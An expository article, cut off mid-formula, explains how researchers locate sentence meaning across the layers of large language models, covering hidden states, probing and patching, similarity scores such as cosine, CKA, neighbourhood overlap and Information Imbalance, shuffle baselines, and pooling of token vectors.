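# Tracking semantic representations across the layers of large language models

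## Tokens, layers and hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In between, it works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and revises them in a fixed series of stages called layers. Anyone who runs an open model can record every vector at every layer, and researchers do this to find which layers represent a sentence's meaning. The answer matters to linguists, who have long disagreed over how separate meaning and grammar are, and to engineers, who build search and classification systems on such vectors.

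*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compares the sentence "We must carefully observe the rules" with other sentences that share its meaning or its syntax. "The rules must be followed with care" means nearly the same in a different order and partly different words. "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" is a Spanish translation. "We can barely see the stars" has an unrelated meaning but the same sequence of parts of speech as the original (pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, plural noun). In a layer that represents meaning, the original should be closer to the paraphrase and the translation than to the sentence about stars. The model has a separate vector for each piece of the sentence at each layer, and no single vector for the whole sentence, so the researcher must decide which vectors to use and how.

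### From text to vectors

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes text. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and its own way of splitting text into them. In *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The example sentence has six common words, and the arithmetic below assumes one token for each.

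An embedding layer turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table. According to its configuration file, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a vector length of 4,096, so its table holds about 622 million numbers. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so the token "observe" starts from the same vector whether it means "obey" in a sentence about rules or "watch" in a sentence about birds.

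Context enters through the layers, each of which consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between token positions. From the vector at each position the model computes three shorter ones, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. How well the query at position $t$ matches the key at position $t'$ determines a weight:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

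Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function scales the weights for each position $t$ so that they are positive and sum to one. Position $t$ then receives the weighted sum of the values from all the positions it can draw on. Each layer of Qwen3-8B runs 32 of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

The feed-forward step, which many papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately, so anything the vector at "rules" contains about "observe" must have arrived through attention. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic form of the step as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number of the result, and $W_2$ returns it to its original length. In Qwen3-8B the expanded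 vector has 12,288 numbers, three times the original length.

The causal mask, which is built into the architecture, lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the formula above, $A_{t,t'}$ is zero whenever $t'$ comes after $t$. In the example, the word that settles the sense of "observe" is "rules", which comes two tokens later. At every layer, the vector at "observe" is therefore identical to the one the model would compute for "We must carefully observe the birds". The earlier words may favour one sense over the other, but the model cannot draw on the whole sentence until it reaches "rules".

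### The residual stream

Attention and the feed-forward step do not replace the vector they work on. They add to it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for their value between the two steps, Barez and colleagues give the rule as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation that rescales the vectors. Applying the formula at each layer makes $h_\ell$ the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers up to $\ell$ have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis of small models on this sum. They called it the residual stream, the running vector at one token position to which each layer adds its output. A hidden state is the value of that vector after a given layer.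 Some authors, including Lincroft and colleagues, call a hidden state an "activation".

Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information. Finding information at layer 30 therefore doesn't show that layer 30 produced it, since it may have been there since layer 5.

The other property is that the individual numbers in a hidden state have no privileged meaning. One could rotate the whole vector space, adjust every matrix that acts on it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore generally work with distances and directions between whole vectors. The similarity score that Acevedo and colleagues use, for instance, stays the same after any rotation of the data.

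After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B this gives 151,936 scores, or logits, which a softmax converts into probabilities for the next token. To write text, the model chooses a token according to these probabilities, appends it to its input and runs again. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains the unembedding step with diagrams. Lenses, a family of methods for reading intermediate layers, apply a version of the same step to those layers' hidden states.

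A language model predicts the next word at every position in the text. People who know these models only from chat windows tend to assume that prediction happens once, at the end, a confusion Lincroft and colleagues encountered in a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students. At "carefully", for example, the hidden state begins as a vector for that word and ends as a basis for guessing the next one. Neither the first layer nor the last is an obvious place to look for the meaning of a sentence, which gives some reason to look at the layers in between.

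### The array behind a layer curve

The hidden states for one text form a three-dimensional array. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write it as $H \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times T \times D}$, with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and $D$ features. The hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is the vector $h_{\ell,t}$, whose $D$ numbers are the features.

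For the example sentence in Qwen3-8B, $T$ is 6 and $D$ is 4,096. The model has 36 layers, but the usual software also returns the embeddings, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a page of its programming documentation, explains. That makes 37 sets of vectors:

$$37 \times 6 \times 4{,}096 = 909{,}312 \text{ numbers.}$$

At two bytes per number, the hidden states for a 35-character sentence take up 1.8 megabytes. Acevedo and colleagues ran their main experiments on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 61 layers and a vector length of 7,168, so six tokens produce about 2.67 million numbers.

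Layer numbers are not comparable between models of such different sizes, so researchers often use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers. The input is then at 0 and the output at 1. Layer 18 is at 0.5 in Qwen3-8B and at about 0.3 in DeepSeek-V3. Both models can be plotted on this scale, but layers at the same relative depth do not necessarily serve the same function. Hugging Face warns that certain models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, so a sudden change at the final point of a curve may come from that step alone.

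A curve over layers has one value per layer, or 37 values for Qwen3-8B, regardless of how many sentences are used to compute it. Two thousand sentences like the example would produce 1.8 billion numbers. Reducing these numbers to a curve takes several decisions, each of which could change the curve's shape.

The researcher first chooses the inputs. Many studies use matched pairs, two inputs that share one property, such as a sentence and its translation. If the two inputs also share names, numbers or word order, their vectors could be similar even at a layer that represents little of their meaning.

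Next the researcher decides which token positions to include. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) point out that a sentence's meaning should arise from all its tokens together, but attention can concentrate information from several tokens in one, so a researcher who chooses the wrong position could miss it. They left out the last two tokens of each sentence because these were consistently punctuation marks, which make unrelated sentences look similar.

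Pooling then turns the vectors at the chosen positions into a single vector, by averaging them, concatenating them or keeping only the last. Averaging discards word order, which could make two paraphrases look more similar and two sentences with the same grammar look less similar.

All this applies to the text a model is given, but a model also computes hidden states for the text it generates. Wang and colleagues give a model the caption of an image, instruct it to imagine the scene, and collect the hidden states of the 128 tokens it produces. Results for generated tokens could differ from those for prompt tokens because the context for each generated token includes the model's own earlier output.

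Finally, the researcher needs a score for how alike two sets of vectors are. A score based only on each sentence's nearest neighbour could be highest at a different layer from a score based on all the distances.

### Information present and information used

Some studies train a probe instead of comparing pairs of sentences. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to test whether some property can be read from them. To test for the sense of "observe", for example, a researcher collects several hundred sentences containing the word, labels each one "obey" or "watch", and records the hidden state $h$ of the final token at layer 12. The simplest probe is linear and computes $\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$, where training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to fit the labels and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on sentences that were not in its training data, layer 12 contains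 information about the sense. Repeating this at every layer shows how the probe's accuracy changes with depth.

High probe accuracy has several possible explanations. If most of the "obey" sentences end in "rules" or "law", the probe may be detecting only those nouns. A complex probe may also compute the property from simpler information in the hidden states, even if the model never computed it. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for this reason, and a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher assigns labels at random, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference means that the probe's capacity could account for the result. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

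Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a vector, not that the model uses it. A layer's output can remain in the residual stream, where a probe will find it, even if no later layer uses it. Similarity scores have the same limit. Finding that a sentence and its translation have neighbouring vectors at layer 20 does not show that the model's output depends on their closeness.

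To show use, a researcher has to change the vector and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction $w$ that a linear probe has found and removes it from the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If removing information from a model makes it worse at a task, that information probably mattered, though the removal may have damaged something else too. The information may also have mattered even if performance doesn't change, because the model may hold the same information in another form or reach the answer in another way.

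Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, rather than deleting part of it. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the hidden state at one layer and position, then runs it on the second and substitutes the stored hidden state at the corresponding place. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, the substituted hidden state was enough to account for the difference between the two answers.

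In *J-Space*, researchers at Anthropic describe more selective changes. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant". Its answer changed from 8 to 6, although the question names neither animal. They also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The swap affected one task and had no visible effect on the other, so a claim that a model uses some piece of information needs to specify what it uses the information for.

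## Measuring whether two sentences are represented alike

Researchers test for meaning indirectly because no one can tell what a vector of 4,096 numbers represents by looking at it. They compare the vectors for pairs of inputs that mean nearly the same thing but differ in form. If the two inputs share only their meaning, any similarity between their vectors must come from that meaning. In their 2025 translation study, Acevedo and colleagues paired sentences from novels with their translations, photographs with other photographs of the same kind of object, and photographs with captions. The pairs of photographs and captions isolate meaning best because pixels and words have no surface form in common.

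### What else a pair can share

The premise holds only approximately for sentences, because a sentence and its translation can share words. The name "Emma" and the loan word "hotel" are spelled the same in English and Italian, so a model that reads both languages may start from the same embeddings for them. In that case, part of the similarity between a sentence and its translation is present before the first layer. Final punctuation, which the translation study left out, has the same effect.

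*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared separate models that shared no embeddings, each trained on one language with its own vocabulary. English and Chinese sentences still scored 0.82 on CKA (defined below; maximum 1) when they were paired with their translations, and 0.23 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Shared tokens can't explain that gap. Shared names might explain some of it, because if ten sentences mention Emma, each model may group those ten together, and the groupings would match even if the sentences had only the name in common.

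Length could also explain the similarity, since long sentences have long translations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compares the vectors for various programming languages with those for English. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between this similarity and average program length was as strong as 0.96. Sentences vary less in length than programs do, and the translation study used only sentences of 40 to 80 tokens, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

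Shared topic is harder to rule out as the reason two sentences are represented alike. "He forgave her" and "He never forgave her" have the same topic and opposite meanings, and a layer that represents only topic would represent them alike. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that models of images and models of text agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. They point out that in a small collection, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models simply because nothing closer is available. A layer could therefore score highly on two thousand sentences by separating those about dinners from those about shipwrecks, whether or not it separates two different claims about the same dinner.

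Grammar alone can also produce a high score. In their 2026 syntax study, Acevedo and colleagues compared sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. With concatenated tokens, these pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, on a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and the maximum is 1. Translations often keep some of the original's grammar, so a high score for translations needs to be compared with the scores of pairs that share only grammar.

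### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The simplest score for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine of 0.95 between a sentence and its translation may not be evidence of shared meaning, because in many models unrelated sentences score almost as high. The vectors in these models are anisotropic, meaning that most of them point in similar directions, within a narrow cone.

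Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If two unrelated sentences have individual parts at right angles to each other, the cosine between their hidden states is 9/10, or 0.90. If two translations have individual parts with a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between their hidden states is 9.5/10, or 0.95. Subtracting the common vector changes these cosines to 0 and 0.5, which widens the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.5.

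In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that two randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Later models vary widely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between different prompts of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model. In the three code models of *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, random pairs had cosine similarities of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 even at the layer where the vectors were most spread out.

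The choice of vector matters within a single model too. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The final states for "The cat sat on the mat" and for a sentence about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. By contrast, averages of the model's token outputs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.453 across ten unrelated sentences.

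Anisotropy can change with depth, which can distort a curve of cosine similarity over layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Llama models, cosines between random words jump at the second layer and then fall. A raw cosine curve for translations could show the same jump even if the translations had become no more alike relative to other sentences. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average vector at each layer, or by reporting the gap between the cosine for matched pairs and the cosine for random pairs. Proposed causes of anisotropy include rare tokens, self-attention and a few unusually large activations.

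### Centered kernel alignment

Cosine similarity requires both vectors to lie in the same space, so it cannot compare a vector from Qwen3-8B with one from DeepSeek-V3. CKA gets round this by comparing two tables of similarities. Let $u_i$ be the vector for the $i$-th of $n$ English sentences, and $v_i$ the vector for its translation. The tables are $K_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j$ and $L_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$. Centering, written $K_c = HKH$ with $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, has the same effect as subtracting the average vector from every $u_i$. CKA is then the cosine between the two centered tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

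$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (K_c)_{ij}(L_c)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K_c)_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (L_c)_{ij}^2}}$$

A high CKA value means that sentences with similar vectors in English tend to have similar vectors in translation. It doesn't require an English sentence to be near its own translation. CKA can be 1 even if the English vectors all lie in one region of the space and the Italian vectors in another. Both neighbourhood scores described below share this property.

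Several groups have recently questioned CKA's reliability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated vectors score above zero, and that this baseline grows with $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. For random vectors, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so random vectors of that size would score about 0.67 with 2,000 samples. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, which lowers the baseline. Zhou and colleagues found 0.17 for shuffled translations, averaged over 36 language pairs.

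The bias is worst for concatenated tokens. Concatenating the representations of twenty tokens from DeepSeek-V3 gives a vector of 143,360 numbers, while the translation study had between 1,000 and 3,000 sentence pairs. In the first layers, CKA was very high for these vectors, but two scores based on neighbours were low. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that the high CKA is an artefact of the number of dimensions, and the $d/n$ argument supports this.

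A standard correction, debiased CKA, sets the diagonal of each table to zero because a sentence's similarity to itself gives no information about its relation to other sentences. It also adjusts the centering to match. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on shuffled image and caption pairs, which had no correspondence left to detect. Adding random noise to the text vectors raised ordinary CKA but left debiased CKA unchanged.

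Even the debiased version retains some bias. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They instead study the distance between the two centered tables. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, whose expected error depends on the number of inputs and features in the sample and does not grow with the complexity of the inputs. Unlike CKA, the distance depends on scale, so a curve over layers would need rescaling if the hidden states grow longer with depth.

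CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows in a short derivation that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. A low value at some layer is therefore weak evidence that shared information is missing there.

### Neighbourhood overlap

Neighbourhood overlap uses only each sentence's closest neighbours. Let $\mathcal{N}_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ sentences nearest to sentence $i$ in one set of vectors, and $\mathcal{N}_k^Y(i)$ those nearest to it in the other. The score is the average share they have in common:

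$$\mathrm{NO}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}_k^X(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^Y(i) \rvert}{k}$$

The score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. The score doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, which is an advantage over CKA.

The size of the collection affects more than the chance level. Koepke and colleagues compared an image model with a language model on pictures and captions, using ten neighbours. The overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collection, the ten nearest items are much closer to the original, so the score measures much finer agreement. When they kept $k$ at one hundredth of the collection's size, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Two overlap values are comparable only if they use the same $k$ and $n$, or at least the same ratio of $k$ to $n$.

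The score also has a strict cutoff, so with $k = 10$, a neighbour that slips from tenth place to eleventh counts as a complete miss. On translations, the overlap peaked at roughly 0.4 for averaged tokens and 0.1 for the last token alone. Acevedo and colleagues argue that the cutoff makes these values understate the agreement.

### Information Imbalance

Information Imbalance uses the neighbour's actual rank, so a near miss costs little. For each sentence $i$, the researcher finds its nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in the vectors $X$, then looks up how that same item ranks among the neighbours of $i$ in the vectors $Y$. With $N$ sentences, the score is the average rank multiplied by $2/(N-1)$:

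$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^Y_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

Suppose $X$ contains 1,001 English sentences and $Y$ contains their Spanish translations. In $X$, the nearest neighbour of "We must carefully observe the rules" is "Everyone has to obey the law". If the Spanish version of the second sentence is the 25th nearest to the Spanish version of the first, its rank is 25. An average rank of 25 over all the sentences gives a score of $2 \times 25/1{,}000 = 0.05$. If the English vectors contained no information about the Spanish ones, the neighbour would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the average rank would be about 500 and the score about 1.

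The syntax study uses a symmetric version, in effect 1 minus the average of the two directions, so higher values mean more similarity. With about 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means that a nearest neighbour in one set ranks about 300th in the other. That is far better than the 1,000th expected by chance, but a looser match than a reader might expect from a score of 0.7.

Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced the score to find out which of two distance measures holds more information. The score is asymmetric because one measure may predict the other without the reverse being true. If $y = x^2$, knowing $x$ fixes $y$, and points close in $x$ are also close in $y$. But a $y$ of 9 could come from an $x$ of 3 or −3, so points close in $y$ may be far apart in $x$. Computing the score in both directions distinguishes four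 cases: the two spaces are equivalent, they are independent, one contains the other's information, or each has some information the other lacks.

Acevedo and colleagues tested the score on artificial data for which they knew the answer. They drew 2,500 points $X$ from a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution and computed $Y = BX + \varepsilon$, where $B$ is a matrix and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The rank of $B$, meaning the number of independent directions it preserves, ranged from one to ten. $X$ is more informative than $Y because $Y$ is a noisy copy that often loses some of $X$'s directions. $\Delta(X \to Y)$ was clearly lower than $\Delta(Y \to X)$. CKA, neighbourhood overlap and a rank correlation between the two sets of distances all reflected how much the copying had weakened the match, but they could not show which of the two was the copy because they are symmetric.

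In a second test, the researchers compared a long Gaussian vector with a shorter one that kept only some of its components. When the long vector had 100 components, Information Imbalance again showed which vector contained the other. It was more sensitive than neighbourhood overlap when the two shared few components, and less sensitive when they shared many. With 100,000 components, CKA was close to 1 even when the shorter vector kept only a small fraction of them. The rank-based scores still distinguished small fractions from larger ones, but Information Imbalance became nearly the same in both directions. Nearly equal imbalances are therefore poor evidence that two sets of very long vectors are equally informative.

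An asymmetric score can show which of two representations better predicts the other, which a symmetric score cannot. In the late layers of DeepSeek-V3, for instance, English vectors predict Italian ones better than Italian vectors predict English ones. The score doesn't show why. The English vectors might represent finer shades of meaning, or the Italian ones might be noisier, as $Y$ was in the first test. Better prediction also doesn't mean that one representation causes the other.

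### Where the choice of score changes the result

The largest recent dispute over these scores concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge, even between models of text and models of images. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence after correcting each score for its chance level. The correlation between language-model ability and CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that this contrast alone doesn't settle which difference between the scores is responsible, because CKA is global and compares distances, whereas overlap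 is local and compares relations.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace part of the disagreement to how layers are compared. Gröger and colleagues, like Huh and colleagues before them, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The highest of many scores is high partly by chance, and this effect is larger for deeper models because they have more layers to compare. Correcting for it can overshoot. For one family of Llama models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or at the end, the trend did not reverse. They consider it an open question whether distances converge.

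Their more general point, which applies to any layer curve, is that neighbourhood overlap and CKA can give different results without contradicting each other, because CKA is the stricter test. If one model's distances were a stretched version of another's, with the order of all distances unchanged, neighbourhood overlap would be perfect but CKA could fall.

Practical comparisons have found no similarity score that is best overall. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether similarity between African languages predicts how well a skill learned in one transfers to another. The average correlation with transfer was 0.41 for the cosine gap and 0.10 for CKA. Combining results from different models can be misleading. On one task, the cosine gap correlated positively with transfer within each model, at 0.37 to 0.60, but the correlation was −0.18 when all the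 models were pooled. Differences in anisotropy between models could produce this reversal. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) also found no score consistently best across its three tasks.

The choice of measure may matter less when the goal is only to find the layers where similarity peaks. Agreement among measures with different weaknesses is better evidence than a high value on any one of them. On translations in DeepSeek-V3, CKA, overlap and Information Imbalance all reached their best values in the same central layers when token representations were averaged.

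### Shuffled pairs, random pairs and untrained models

Every score needs a baseline, which researchers usually get by shuffling the translations. They keep all the vectors but pair each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence. This removes the correspondence between the pairs without changing vector length, anisotropy or the number of samples. In the translation study, shuffling raised Information Imbalance to about 1 at every layer, as expected. For cosine similarity, random pairs of sentences from the same layer provide the baseline.

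Skipping this step can produce misleading results. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examines a score for how well language models match brain recordings and finds that it still reached 83 to 92 percent of its original value after the correspondence had been destroyed.

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffle into a correction. They repeat it 200 times, take the 95th percentile $\tau$ of the resulting scores together with the original one, and rescale:

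$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

The maximum score stays at 1, and any score at or below $\tau$ becomes 0. With Zhou and colleagues' shuffled average of 0.17 in place of $\tau$, their average of 0.78 for true translations would become 0.73. A researcher who reports only the best layer's score also has to apply each shuffle to all layers and take the highest score from each shuffle.

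A full shuffle cannot isolate meaning because it breaks the match in names, length and topic as well as the match in meaning. The gap in score between true and shuffled translations therefore shows only that the sentences in a pair share something specific to that pair, although Zhou and colleagues write that it isolates semantic correspondence. A stricter control would exchange translations only among sentences of similar length from the same novel. If the score then fell as low as it does under a full shuffle, length and topic could account for little of the original result. No shuffle corrects for an unrepresentative choice of sentences, as Xiong and colleagues note for baselines of this kind.

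Another control is an untrained model, which has the same tokeniser and architecture as the trained one but random weights, so it has learned nothing about meaning. Two sentences with the same names or punctuation may still get similar vectors in it. If translations score well above shuffled pairs in the untrained model, that part of the similarity comes from shared tokens or length. Zhou and colleagues approximate this control by training models on different amounts of text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and CKA between translations rose at each step. But even their smallest models had learned something, and the models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes had fewer parameters than the others (39 million against 125 million), so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training.

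## One vector per sentence: averaging, concatenating or taking the last token

CKA, neighbourhood overlap and Information Imbalance all compare one vector per sentence, but a model computes one vector per token. Researchers mainly use three pooling rules to get from many vectors to one. If a sentence has hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at some layer, the rules give

$$\text{last token: } h_T \qquad \text{mean: } \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \qquad \text{concatenation: } [h_1; h_2; \dots; h_T]$$

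In Qwen3-8B, the last-token representation of "We must carefully observe the rules" is the 4,096 numbers at "rules". Mean pooling also gives 4,096 numbers, and concatenating the vectors of all six tokens gives 24,576.

### What each rule keeps and loses

The last token is a natural choice in a generative model because the causal mask lets only that token draw on the whole sentence. Taking only its vector loses any information at earlier positions that the model didn't copy forward. The model also uses this vector to predict the next word.

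Mean pooling gives every token equal weight and works for texts of any length, but it loses information about how much the token vectors differ from each other. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same average, (1, 0), as a text whose two token vectors are both (1, 0).

Averaging also loses word order. If "dog" has the fixed vector (2, 0), "bites" has (0, 3) and "man" has (1, 0), then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both average to (1, 1). Concatenation distinguishes them, giving (2, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0) for the first and (1, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0) for the second. In a language model, the two averages are equal only at the embedding layer. After attention, the vector at "man" in the first sentence can contain information about a dog that bites. In the second sentence, "man" comes first, so its vector can't contain that information. The average over a deeper layer can therefore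 reflect word order indirectly.

Concatenation discards nothing, but it requires the same number of tokens from every sentence and it compares them position by position. For two concatenated sentences $U$ and $V$, the squared distance is

$$\lVert U - V \rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert u_t - v_t \rVert^2.$$

This causes trouble with translations. If each word is one token, the third token from the end is "observe" in the English example and "cuidadosamente" (carefully) in the Spanish one. When a researcher measures how far each version is from another sentence in its own language, the two distances depend on different pairs of words, so they can differ even if the model represents every word the same way in both languages.

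### The three rules on the same translations

Acevedo and colleagues tried all three rules in DeepSeek-V3 on the English and Italian sentences from their translation study. They left out the final punctuation, so the last token is the one just before it. They averaged or concatenated the last $T$ tokens of each sentence, and varied $T$. In most of their later experiments, they averaged the last 20 tokens of sentences that were 40 to 80 tokens long.

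Information Imbalance, where lower is better, was lowest in the central layers for all three methods. Averaging gave the lowest values, followed by concatenation, and both gave much lower values than the last token alone. The methods ranked in the same order from best to worst on neighbourhood overlap, where concatenation peaked at roughly 0.2.

The rules differed more at the two ends of the network. In the first layers, averaging more tokens improved the score, but concatenating more did not. In deep layers, the score rose with each increase in the number of averaged tokens, but did not rise steadily with longer concatenations. At the last layer, the last token showed almost no agreement between translations, with a neighbourhood overlap of 0.031 and a CKA of 0.059. Neighbourhood overlap for concatenation was only 0.035.

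Removing the punctuation may partly explain these low values. The last token is then the one just before the punctuation mark, where the model has to predict that mark whatever the sentence is about. By the last layer, the hidden state there may contain little that is specific to the sentence. If the model summarizes a sentence at the full stop, removing it also excluded the position where the last-token rule would have done best.

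### Whether meaning is "spread across many tokens"

Acevedo and colleagues infer from these results that semantic information is spread across many tokens rather than concentrated in the last one. They argue that the agreement between neighbours comes from the correspondence between the sentences, because the agreement disappears when the translations are shuffled. If using more tokens improves the agreement, the added tokens must contain some of the shared information.

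Their result for concatenation complicates this inference. The concatenated vector determines the average, so it contains at least as much information, yet it scores worse. Information Imbalance therefore depends on how strongly the shared information affects the distances between vectors, as well as on how much of it they contain. The last token could likewise contain most of a sentence's meaning and still score badly if other information at that position dominates the distances.

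A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the hidden state at each position is

$$h_t = s + n_t,$$

where $s$ is the meaning of the whole sentence and $n_t$ is independent noise, such as the spelling of the current word or a guess at the next one. Every token, including the last, then contains all of $s$. Averaging 20 tokens leaves $s$ unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by 20, so the average scores better even though the other 19 tokens add no new meaning. Concatenation should fall in between. Random differences partly cancel when the distance formula sums over positions, but the noise at each position keeps its full size. Noise alone could thus produce the order that the researchers found in the central layers.

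Acevedo and colleagues suggest that averaging works better than concatenation because it removes information about position that is irrelevant to meaning. The average is also the part of the sequence that stays constant from token to token, so they take its success as a sign that semantic information varies slowly along a sentence, while information about individual words varies quickly.

"Spread across many tokens" could also mean only that each token mainly represents its own word, so that an average over 20 tokens works like a list of 20 words. The sentence's translation contains roughly the same list but may end with a different word. The result for the first layers fits this reading, because averaging already helps there, before the tokens have exchanged much information.

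Tokens in a sentence have more in common deeper in the network. The researchers measured how well the last token's neighbours predict those of an earlier token in the same sentence. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, the last token was already uninformative about a token some five positions back. Predictability was highest between relative depths of about 0.6 and 0.9, just after the best layers for translations. It was also higher in DeepSeek-V3 than in Llama3-8b, and higher for English than for Italian. Tokens in these layers seem to share information about the sentence, which $s$ represents in the model above. These results are compatible with early layers holding a list of word meanings and later layers partly repeating the sentence's meaning across tokens. In the later layers, the better performance of averaging is therefore only weak evidence that the last token lacks information.

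### Second-order collapse

How much averaging loses in practice depends on whether real texts resemble the example of (1, 1) and (1, −1). In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) propose a score that is high when two texts have similar averages but their token vectors are spread differently around those averages. They call this second-order collapse because the covariance matrix, which describes the spread, is a second-order statistic, while the average is a first-order one.

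For two texts with averages $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the score is

$$(1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma,$$

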